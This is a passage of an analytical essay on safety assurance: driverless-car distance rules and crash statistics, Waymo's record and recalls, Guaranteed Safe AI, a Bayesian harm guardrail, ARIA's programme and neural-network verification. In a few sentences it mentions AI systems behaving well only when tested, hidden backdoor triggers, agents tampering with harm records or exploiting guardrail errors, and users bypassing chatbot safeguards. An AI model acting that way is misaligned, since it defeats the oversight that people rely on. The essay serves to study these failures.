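If the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the car must accelerate at no more than $a$ during the response time and then brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The gap was still just safe when this response began, so the car avoids contact. The same argument applies each time the gap gets too short. The rule works much like a safety filter with a barrier condition, where the safe set is every state with a gap of at least $d_{\min}$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a computer theorem prover to prove the rule for following another car, and compiled the verified model into code for testing against a driving simulation.

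### If the car in front brakes harder than assumed

The table keeps the following car at 39 metres and changes only how hard the car in front really brakes.

| Braking of front car (m/s²) | Gap needed (m) | Result with a gap of 39 m |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | Stops with 19 m to spare |
| 8 | 39 | Just stops in time |
| 10 | 50 | Hits the front car at 42 km/h |
| 12 | 58 | Hits it at 54 km/h |
| Stops instantly | 95 | Hits it at 94 km/h |

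A braking rate of 10 m/s² is plausible, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use it for a car in another example. If the following car in that row braked at 7 m/s² instead of the assumed 6, it would stop just in time to avoid the crash.

A wrong braking rate is a parametric mismatch, and the designer can protect against it by assuming a larger $b_f$. The last row is closer to a structural mismatch, because the formula assumes that the front car slows by braking, but a car that hits a stationary lorry stops much faster than braking would stop it.

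Allowing for an instant stop would mean treating every car ahead as if it were already standing still. At motorway speed that requires a gap of 95 metres, or more than three seconds, whereas many people follow at less than half that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say such caution would prevent a normal flow of traffic, so they want regulators to decide what a driver may reasonably assume about others. Aircraft designers face the same trade-off between margin and performance, but here the uncertainty set describes other people's behaviour.

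### What the proof leaves out

RSS guarantees that the car will never cause a crash, under rules that define what counts as causing one. If every road user followed the rules, there would be no collisions. But other people don't always follow them, and a car surrounded by traffic can't avoid being hit if a neighbouring car swerves.

The rules allow some crashes in which nobody involved is to blame. Suppose a driverless car follows another car at a safe distance, and that car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The driverless car may have no time to stop. Under RSS, the driverless car isn't responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance too. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision.

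The proof also assumes that the car knows where everything is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception separately, with a target of one dangerous sensing error per billion hours. They propose three independent sensing systems and a majority vote. If each system misses a danger with probability $p$ per hour, and reports a false one equally often, the vote goes wrong with probability at most

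$$6\,c\,p^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if any two systems err independently and larger if they tend to err together. With $p=10^{-5}$ and $c=1$, this gives $6\times10^{-10}$, which meets the target. Testers could check a $p$ of that size with something like 100,000 hours of recorded driving, instead of a billion.

But suppose that when one system errs, another makes the same error one time in ten. Then $c$ is 10,000 and the bound rises to $6\times10^{-6}$. The argument for a small $c$ is that the sensors have different physical weaknesses, since metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras, and bad weather affects cameras more than radar. That is sensible, but programmers who worked separately on the same task made more joint errors than they would have if their errors were independent. Measuring joint errors this rare would take about as much driving as the scheme was meant to avoid.

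### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how much driving the statistical argument requires. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars must cover

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

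without a single death, which is the 3/n rule applied to miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. At the time, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in six years.

This is the best case, because one death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to assess injury rates.

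Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argued that any change to the planning software restarts the mileage count, because the change could have introduced a new fault. They doubted that simulation could replace the missing miles. Even a simulator that perfectly predicts the crash rate of one version of the software may be wrong about the next, if the new version occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers and the simulator doesn't include their confusion. The same problem is familiar in control, where a model can fit recorded data and then fail once a different controller acts on the system.

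### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has since driven almost exactly that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to June 2026, and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
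|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The first row has only three crashes, so the estimate is uncertain, but if the human figure is right, the 95% confidence interval still puts the reduction at 85% or more. The latest peer-reviewed study, by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found an 85% reduction in serious injuries.

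The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human figure, but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below it. The 48% figure includes crashes in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) cites a separate study in which Waymo's cars ran into the back of others 91% less often than human drivers did. So the cars seem to be very good at avoiding the crash that the RSS distance rule addresses, but much less able to prevent crashes in which another driver breaks that rule.

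That separate study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. It compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human ones and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. It also found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

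### Disputes over the human benchmark

People don't report every crash to the police, while the regulator requires Waymo to report even fairly minor ones. Waymo therefore raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so most of the reduction does not come from the correction.

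IIHS dealt with the problem by judging which incidents a reasonable person would have reported. Only 22% of 736 crashes involving vehicles from several companies met that standard. This method relies heavily on judgement, and results for individual cities differ widely. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different outcomes, and Waymo also weights the human crash rate towards the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous. This adjustment is fair in principle, but it makes the result depend on a model of where human crashes happen.

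Another objection is that the average human driver is a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly answers this. Its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than recent models. The recent models still had ordinary drivers, so the study does not compare Waymo's cars with sober, attentive drivers. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate crash rates for that group.

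A robotaxi is also empty part of the time, which probably lowers the injury figures a little. But Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%.

### Whether anyone can judge fatal crashes yet

At the national rate, there would be about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would only just reach Kalra and Paddock's lowest threshold. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison because it includes motorways. Waymo publishes no separate figure for fatal crashes and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant one.

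The figures for serious injuries are encouraging because that category includes deaths. But they imply a similar fall in deaths only if driverless cars have roughly the same mix of serious and fatal crashes as human drivers. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about known kinds of crash, but it depends on the simulator's accuracy.

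More driving will make the estimate more precise only gradually. *Waymo Safety Methodology* gives Waymo's total up to September 2025 as 127 million miles, so Waymo added about 16 million a month over the next nine months. At that pace, Waymo would take more than 40 years to reach the 8.8 billion miles needed for a precise estimate, though its fleet is growing.

Waymo collected most of these miles from a commercial service, after it had decided that the cars were safe enough to release, so Kalra and Paddock's objection to using mileage as proof before release still holds. The total also combines miles from many versions of the software. Waymo says that splitting the data by version would leave too little for each to make reliable comparisons.

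### School buses and closed motorway lanes

American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars sometimes drove past buses in this situation. The company updated its software and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). Its recall filing mentioned no collisions.

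The fix does not seem to have been enough. On 6 November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025, by which date Waymo said all its cars had the new software.

Crash statistics are a poor way to find this fault. If one illegal pass in a thousand hit a child, there would still be a 90% chance of no collision in a hundred passes. A message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety engineers' mailing-list discussion, argues more generally that overall failure rates can hide concentrated risks and negligent driving.

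RSS would not automatically catch it either. To keep traffic moving, the model lets a car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not suddenly jump into the road. That is a bad assumption near a stopped school bus. The model can use different assumptions in different places, but someone has to know about the exception and specify it, and the car has to recognise the bus.

A similar problem appeared on freeways, which Waymo's published comparison leaves out because its cars have driven few miles there. In June 2026 the company recalled its cars after several drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November it issued two more recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic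 by hand. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that both November recalls covered all 4,488 vehicles.

Days earlier, California had barred the cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* says Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault. At the end of November, Waymo had no final software fix and was keeping its cars off all freeways.

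Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list cones, temporary signs and police activity among the things a car's sensing system must detect, and their proof assumes that it detects them correctly. If it misses them, the car could keep a safe distance from every other vehicle and still drive through a construction site.

### Safety cases and standards

Developers now usually combine the two kinds of evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo sets criteria for the vehicle's hardware, its driving behaviour and the way the company operates it, and checks each new version against them before release. After release, it uses crash statistics to test whether this process leads to safe cars. Waymo says the statistics do not establish what level of safety is enough.

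Standards divide the work in a similar way. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronics and software, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a bug. A car can meet it and still make a dangerous decision when every part is working as designed. No standard covered such decisions when Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote in 2017. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault, for example when low sun interferes with a sensor. IEEE 2846, from the same year, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to state, such as how hard the car in front may brake, but doesn't set their values. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case and continued checks of its assumptions once the cars are on the road.

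Checking the distance formula's assumptions takes far less driving than counting deaths. A fleet encounters thousands of braking cars for every serious crash, so it can soon measure how often cars brake harder than 8 m/s². This makes the safety argument a grey-box one, because it combines a formula specified by people with a frequency of hard braking estimated from data.

Mileage can also add to confidence that came from engineering. A reply to Kalra and Paddock in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* recommends asking how much the driving adds to what the developer could already claim, since nobody would build such a car without many precautions. Suppose that the engineering evidence makes an assessor 90% confident that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human one, and that the assessor gives the other 10% to a rate twice the human one. A hundred million miles without a death would be likely in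 the first case (90%) and unlikely in the second (11%). By Bayes' rule, confidence in the safer rate becomes

$$\frac{0.9\times0.90}{0.9\times0.90+0.1\times0.11}\approx 0.99$$

An assessor who started at 50% would reach only 89%. With good engineering evidence, the driving therefore supports a strong claim sooner than Kalra and Paddock's calculation suggests. But miles on city streets are weak evidence of how the cars handle closed freeway lanes, so when Waymo's cars moved onto freeways, the case for their safety there again had to rest mostly on engineering and testing.

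## Guaranteed Safe AI and the source of its world model

The distance rule for driverless cars covers one activity and one kind of harm. A general AI system might translate a program and then advise a chemist, so a model of its surroundings might have to cover almost anything. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that powerful AI systems should still come with safety guarantees like those for aircraft and nuclear plants. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

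Guaranteed Safe AI has three components. A world model predicts how an AI system's outputs will affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the output, or the system itself, meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't. As with a safety filter, the AI system can remain a black box, because the guarantee depends only on these three components.

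How hard this is depends on the task. For an AI that translates programs from one language to another, the specification is that the new program does the same thing as the original and has none of the listed kinds of security holes. The world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Dalrymple and colleagues also list an AI that proposes ways to stabilise the climate. Its world model would have to predict how the climate responds to each intervention.

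### Why they don't rely on testing

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testers can find faults in an AI system but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI spent several months evaluating ChatGPT, they note, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A model could even contain a planted trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. Widespread use of powerful AI will change the world, so the conditions of the test will not last.

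"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" concedes that testing can support modest claims. It says that if a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing the million miles without an intervention. At 95% confidence, the 3/n rule supports only an upper limit of three failures per million miles.

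They take civil engineering as their model for doing better. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. The rate is now below 0.4% per decade, which they attribute to better theory. But bridge engineers could start from Newton's laws, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for an AI system that deals with people.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to build it. The ranking does not account for how likely that is.

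| Level | World model | Main source of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | Data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Data |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models written by people | Data, checked against human models |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | People, possibly with help from machine learning |
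| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Logic |

An abstraction is sound if it never rules out anything the real system can do. Suppose a braking car always slows by between 5 and 9 metres per second each second, depending on its tyres, its brakes and the road. A model that allows any value from 4 to 10 is sound, though vague, while one that allows only 8 is precise but unsound, because the car usually slows at a different rate. Sound abstraction is therefore a form of robust control, with an uncertainty set derived from physics.

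Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-written models, such as those for aircraft controllers and driverless cars, at Level 4 or 5. This seems too high by their own definitions, under which most hand-written engineering models belong at Level 3 at best. For example, experts wrote the aerodynamic model behind the redesigned X-15 controller, but nobody had verified it against the laws of physics, and the simulation set no limit on how fast the tail surfaces could move.

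Learned models can fall anywhere from Level 1 to Level 4, depending on how much people or proof software check them afterwards. If a language model writes a world model as a readable program, experts can raise it to Level 3 by auditing it. A neural network that only predicts what will happen next stays at Level 1, however accurate it is.

### Models of people and economies

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that engineers can write an accurate enough world model by hand for AI systems that interact directly with human users, the world economy or fragile ecosystems. Machine learning would have to supply the model, even though many learned models are confidently wrong in new situations. Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to understand, since such a model would itself amount to a general AI.

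One way to avoid predicting people is to list everything they might do and require the proof to hold in every case. This keeps the model readable but makes it overly cautious, like assuming that every car ahead might stop instantly. If the list includes everything a reader could do with a chatbot's answer, hardly any useful answer will pass. Shortening the list requires knowing what people are unlikely to do, and that knowledge again comes mostly from data.

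The specification has a similar problem. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the verifier would need to predict the results of following the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" is harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to identify a black-box model's beliefs.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" expects a single system to use strict models for its hardware and looser ones for its dealings with society. This is sensible engineering, but a guarantee against harm that depends on how people respond can be only as reliable as the model of their behavior.

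### A small error at every step

Since no world model is perfect, the guarantee has to allow for mistakes. Suppose a proof covers $n$ steps, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Dalrymple and colleagues say that one should then believe the system will meet its specification with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 1,000 steps, this is $0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$, so even a flawless proof supports only 37% confidence. Raising that to 99% requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00001. The last column of the table uses the 3/n rule to find how many consecutive test predictions the model must get right to support the required $\varepsilon$.

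| Steps | Guarantee if $\varepsilon=0.001$ | $\varepsilon$ needed for 99% | Error-free test predictions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.00001 | 300,000 |
| 86,400 | Practically zero | 0.0000001 | 26 million |

The last row is one day of operation at one step per second.

The formula is pessimistic in treating every modelling error as a safety failure, since many errors would do no harm. But it also assumes that $\varepsilon$ limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If $\varepsilon$ is only the overall error rate at each step, the guarantee drops to $1-n\varepsilon$, because the errors could be spread so that no run contains more than one. For 1,000 steps at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the guarantee is zero, because every run could contain exactly one error.

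A bigger problem is that an AI system chooses its actions, whereas a tester usually samples them. If the model is wrong about one possible action in 100,000 and the AI considers a million, about ten of the model's predictions will be wrong. If some of those actions look unusually good because the model fails to predict their dangers, the AI may well pick one of them, and $\varepsilon$ for the chosen action could be close to 1.

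Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying the system for only a short period at a time and comparing the world model's predictions with what happens. If they differ, a simpler backup controller takes over. Dividing 1,000 steps into ten blocks of 100 helps only if the comparison reveals an error while the backup can still prevent the harm. Otherwise the odds stay the same, since $(0.999^{100})^{10} = 0.999^{1000}$. Catching the error in time is realistic when a power grid is drifting away from its normal voltage, but much less so when an AI has published the recipe for a toxin.

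### A learned set of theories, used cautiously

Bengio's approach accepts that the world model will be learned and tries to make it represent its own uncertainty. Instead of one model, the system keeps many theories of the world and updates the probability of each as data arrive. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares these theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote could overrule that member. Always following the member who predicts the most harm would be safe, but it would let members with implausible views block actions. The paper therefore proposes relying on the most pessimistic theory that is still credible.

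Their main theorem defines "credible" for data that need not be independent, such as the record of an agent's own actions. The reciprocal of the true theory's probability never rises on average, so the chance that it ever grows twentyfold is at most one in twenty. In general, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times the probability it started with. The guardrail ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. If

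$$\alpha<\delta\times(\text{starting probability of the true theory})$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory always stays on the list. The highest risk predicted by any theory on the list is then at least as high as the true risk.

If there are 1,024 initially equally likely theories and $\delta$ is 5%, $\alpha$ must be below $0.05/1024$, or about 0.00005. Suppose the data leave three theories with probabilities of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001. The third is still above the threshold, so the guardrail keeps it. If that theory predicts an 80% chance of harm and the other two predict none, the guardrail uses 80% as the risk, although the weighted average prediction is 0.008%.

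Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated game with 1,024 possible reward rules. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions for up to 25 turns, learning the rule from its rewards, but a reward above a certain level caused a fatal explosion. They played 10,000 games with each guardrail. With $\alpha$ close to zero, where the theorem applies, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With a large $\alpha$, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and usually underestimated the risk of the dangerous actions. With values in between, it performed slightly better or slightly worse than averaging the theories' predictions.

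Even a guardrail that used the true rule often let the agent die if it allowed a 10% risk on each turn. Taking that risk 25 times leaves a 7% chance of survival, because $0.9^{25}\approx0.07$. To keep the risk for the whole game below 1%, the limit per turn would have to be about 0.04%.

### What the bound assumes

The theorem requires the true theory to be on the original list with a probability above zero. Bengio and colleagues note that if it isn't, the probability still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth when the data are independent. But the closest available theory can be wrong about harm, just as the straight line fitted to a machine with losses was wrong outside the tested range.

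A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but each theory then starts with a smaller share of the probability. Suppose the starting probability halves with each extra bit needed to write down a theory. A theory only 1,000 bits long, roughly two lines of text, starts at about $10^{-301}$. The evidence against a rival of the same length would then have to reach a factor of more than $10^{300}$ before the guardrail could ignore it. Evidence can reach that factor if the two theories often disagree about what the system observes. If they disagree only about an action that nobody has tried, no such evidence builds up, and the guardrail will keep blocking that action.

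The method needs data about harm, but developers do not have to write down a definition of it. Bengio and colleagues point out that the theory "this action causes harm" and the theory "this action leads someone to record harm" fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. An agent that tampers with the records would make the second theory fit the data better. Before any tampering, a sufficiently cautious guardrail still takes both theories into account, so it could block the first attempt, provided that the first theory counts tampering as harm.

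They list six open problems, including how to limit excessive caution and how to estimate these probabilities with a reasonable amount of computation. Neural networks would probably do the estimating, and an agent might learn to exploit their mistakes. *AI and World Models* (2026) suggests having neural networks propose proofs and inferences while ordinary software checks them. This would catch errors in reasoning, but checking proofs can't show whether the true theory was among those considered.

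In an online discussion of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one commenter doubted that the Bayesian part adds much. The commenter argued that if the starting probabilities favour the patterns that neural networks tend to learn, the result will resemble a handful of separately trained networks, with the same blind spots. A defender replied that ordinary networks often settle on one explanation and discard the alternatives. For example, a network might tell types of tank apart by the time of day in the photographs. Both points seem right. Keeping the alternatives helps if one of them is correct, and that depends on the list of theories and their starting probabilities, which people still have to choose.

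### Disputes over what anyone can model

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) claims that building AI to satisfy proved requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled general AI. This is a stronger claim than the 2024 paper makes, and much of the criticism targets it.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) first objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for existing tools to verify. This does not weaken the proposal much, because the verifier can check an AI's output without analysing the network that produced it. But the objection does apply if the world model is itself a large neural network.

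Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, also argues that someone would still have to show that the world model matches the world, and might do better to study the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps when an assumption is as clear as "the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s²", because others can measure it. A black-box simulator has no explicit assumptions to check, so the reply works well from Level 3 upwards and poorly at Level 1.

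Other critics focus on starting conditions. They argue that even with perfect laws of physics, a verifier could not determine whether a new virus is dangerous without detailed data about the human body. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map one cubic millimetre of brain, about a millionth of the whole. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone cannot supply, and say these facts must come from data, with suitable caution.

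Supporters answer that a safety proof needs only a bound. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair allows the virus to enter, there is no need to simulate a whole body. Supporters accept that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies, for the sake of caution.

The supporters are right that a bound takes far less knowledge than an exact forecast, and the demand for a full simulation is unreasonable. But the bound is sound only if the list of surface proteins and ways into a cell is complete and the predictions of which proteins bind are reliable. It also doesn't cover harmful DNA that isn't a virus. So the reply avoids an impossible measurement but still requires difficult biology, much of which would have to be learned from data.

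The dispute over DNA-synthesis machines shows how much depends on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a machine's products safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a machine that provably cannot make known pathogens on a given list. This is much easier because biologists supply the list and the proof covers only the machine. Engineers could plausibly build such a machine, but it would not stop someone from making a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

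### Whether the model must be as capable as the AI

If an AI can identify dangers that the world model cannot represent, the verifier may approve something harmful. Some critics conclude that the world model would have to be about as capable as the AI it is meant to check. For example, the model would need to represent an unknown security flaw to distinguish code that exploits it from safe code.

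In the same online discussion, a defender of the proposal responds with the example of chess. Learning the rules is much easier than learning to play well. With a model of the rules, a verifier could prove that a chess program cannot lose within a certain number of moves, whatever its opponent does. Human testers could only play many games and hope to find its weaknesses. The example works because everything that matters in chess depends on a few simple rules. Some useful safety properties, such as never sending data outside an approved channel, are similar. Preventing an AI from manipulating people is different because nobody can write down the rules by which people change their minds.

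Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated harmful plans reliably, accurate world models must be possible. The argument shows at most that the AI has such a model, perhaps in a form nobody can audit. And an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might try.

The most serious disagreement is over scope. Supporters say the approach suits fields that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and some accept that it is a poor fit for chatbots. Critics object that supporters point to general AI systems to argue that the approach is urgent, but to these narrower fields to argue that it is feasible. I think the objection is fair. The supporters' best answer is that many narrow guarantees could protect power stations, water systems and computer networks from misused or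 uncontrolled AI. That protection would be valuable, but it would not guarantee how the AI itself behaves.

### ARIA changes course

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) gives its budget as £59 million and says that nine teams would work on applications. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning this would need.

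In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the funding was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected.

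Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, later took over as director and published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million went to tools for writing mathematical models and checking proofs about them. The plan gives a second reason for the change. The programme had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper", but timely international agreement now looked less likely. Ammann chose to focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

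ARIA's *Funding opportunities* offers £20 million for work in this area. Three to six teams will each get about £2.5–3.5 million to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and other teams will try to break it. This tests the software better than a proof alone would, because attackers can look for anything the proof left out.

HACMS, an earlier American military programme, is a good precedent. It put formally verified software on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and Ammann reports that the software held up under sustained attack by testers. The obstacle was the human labour such proofs require, which AI is now reducing. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that AI systems asked to write code together with a proof succeeded 82% of the time in one verification language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third. For existing programs,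 the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. A program of only about 300 lines can check the finished proofs.

### Worlds with written rules

Ammann's plan starts with software, then moves on to parallel programs, computer chips, and physical systems such as energy and transport networks. It treats epidemics, ecosystems and the economy as a separate frontier. The order roughly follows how much of each system people can specify by hand, from most to least. A program's source code completely describes what it should do, and chip designers write down how the processor should execute it. Engineers know the equations for a power grid but have to estimate demand and the weather. Even the form of the equations for an economy is in dispute.

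Dalrymple's stated reasons for turning to software are that it gives faster feedback and that AI is making cyberattacks easier. ARIA does not present the change as an admission that parts of the world are too hard to model, but the choice fits the critics' view of where proofs work best. Making proofs easier to produce removes one of the main obstacles to verifying software, because its rules are already written down. It helps much less with modelling human behaviour, where the difficulty is finding out what the rules are.

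Even for software, the written rules cover only part of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs assumed perfect memory chips, so they did not model the physical behaviour the attackers exploited.

Ammann says that for scientific models of subjects such as the climate, epidemics and the economy, the aim may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A verifier could check that the parts of an epidemic model use the same population figures and do not contradict one another. That would catch mistakes such as mismatched units, which caused NASA to lose a Mars probe. But a consistent model can still be wrong about how people will behave in an epidemic, and only data can correct that.

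## Whether large language models have known dynamics

Software is easier to verify than an economy because people have already written down its rules. A large language model is software too, and anyone who has its weights, the numbers learned in training, can list every multiplication and addition it performs. But according to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly without understanding why it leads to the behaviour they see.

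### Exact arithmetic, unspecified behaviour

Engineers choose a language model's architecture and training procedure. The architecture reveals almost nothing about how the model will behave, because a model with the same architecture could refuse a dangerous request with one set of weights and answer it with another. An aircraft designer's knowledge of an aircraft is more useful for predicting its behavior.

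| Level | Aircraft | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest parts | Air molecules, which nobody tracks | Arithmetic on the weights, known exactly |
| Between | Mass, lift and drag, in equations with measured coefficients | Neurons and the circuits they form, partly understood |
| Where people state safety | Height, speed, attitude and structural load | What the text says, and what people and programs do with it |

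The designer's equations connect the second row to the third. Having a language model's weights is roughly like knowing the position of every air molecule but having no concept of lift.

To do for language models what flight mechanics does for aircraft, a theory would have to use quantities that people can relate to harm and hold in conditions nobody has tested, as Newton's second law holds in a manoeuvre nobody has flown. It would also need a known limit on its error, since designers cannot set a margin without one. Even aircraft models don't fully meet this standard, as the missing speed limit in the X-15 simulation shows, but engineers can usually work out which physical effect is missing from the model.

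### Bounds on the exact network

The most direct approach is to prove properties of a network from its weights. For example, a verifier can try to prove that slight changes to any or all of a photograph's pixels won't change the label a network gives it. There are too many possible images to test, so the verifier calculates limits on the numbers in each layer in turn, up to the output. If the correct label always scores highest within the output limits, no such change can alter the label.

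The simplest method gives every number an interval. Suppose a layer turns $p$ and $q$ into

$$\frac{p-q}{\sqrt2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{p+q}{\sqrt2}$$

which is a rotation by 45 degrees. If $p$ and $q$ both lie between −1 and 1, each output's interval extends to ±1.41. A second such layer extends it to ±2, because the method ignores the fact that both outputs came from the same two inputs. After 20 layers the intervals reach ±1,024, although a rotation lengthens nothing and the true values never exceed 1.41.

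Better verifiers express each number as a linear formula in the original inputs, which handles rotations exactly. Their bounds loosen at nonlinear steps, such as setting negative numbers to zero, which many networks do. If a number may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the verifier replaces this function with a region between straight lines. That region allows an output of up to 0.5 when the input is 0, though the true output is 0. Every layer adds some error like this, and later layers can amplify it. The verifier can remove the error by treating positive and negative inputs as separate cases, but doing so for 50 neurons can produce $2^{50}$ cases, or about a million billion.

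*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combine linear bounds with a selective search through these cases. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A tool that two people built in two months with an AI coding agent came a close second.

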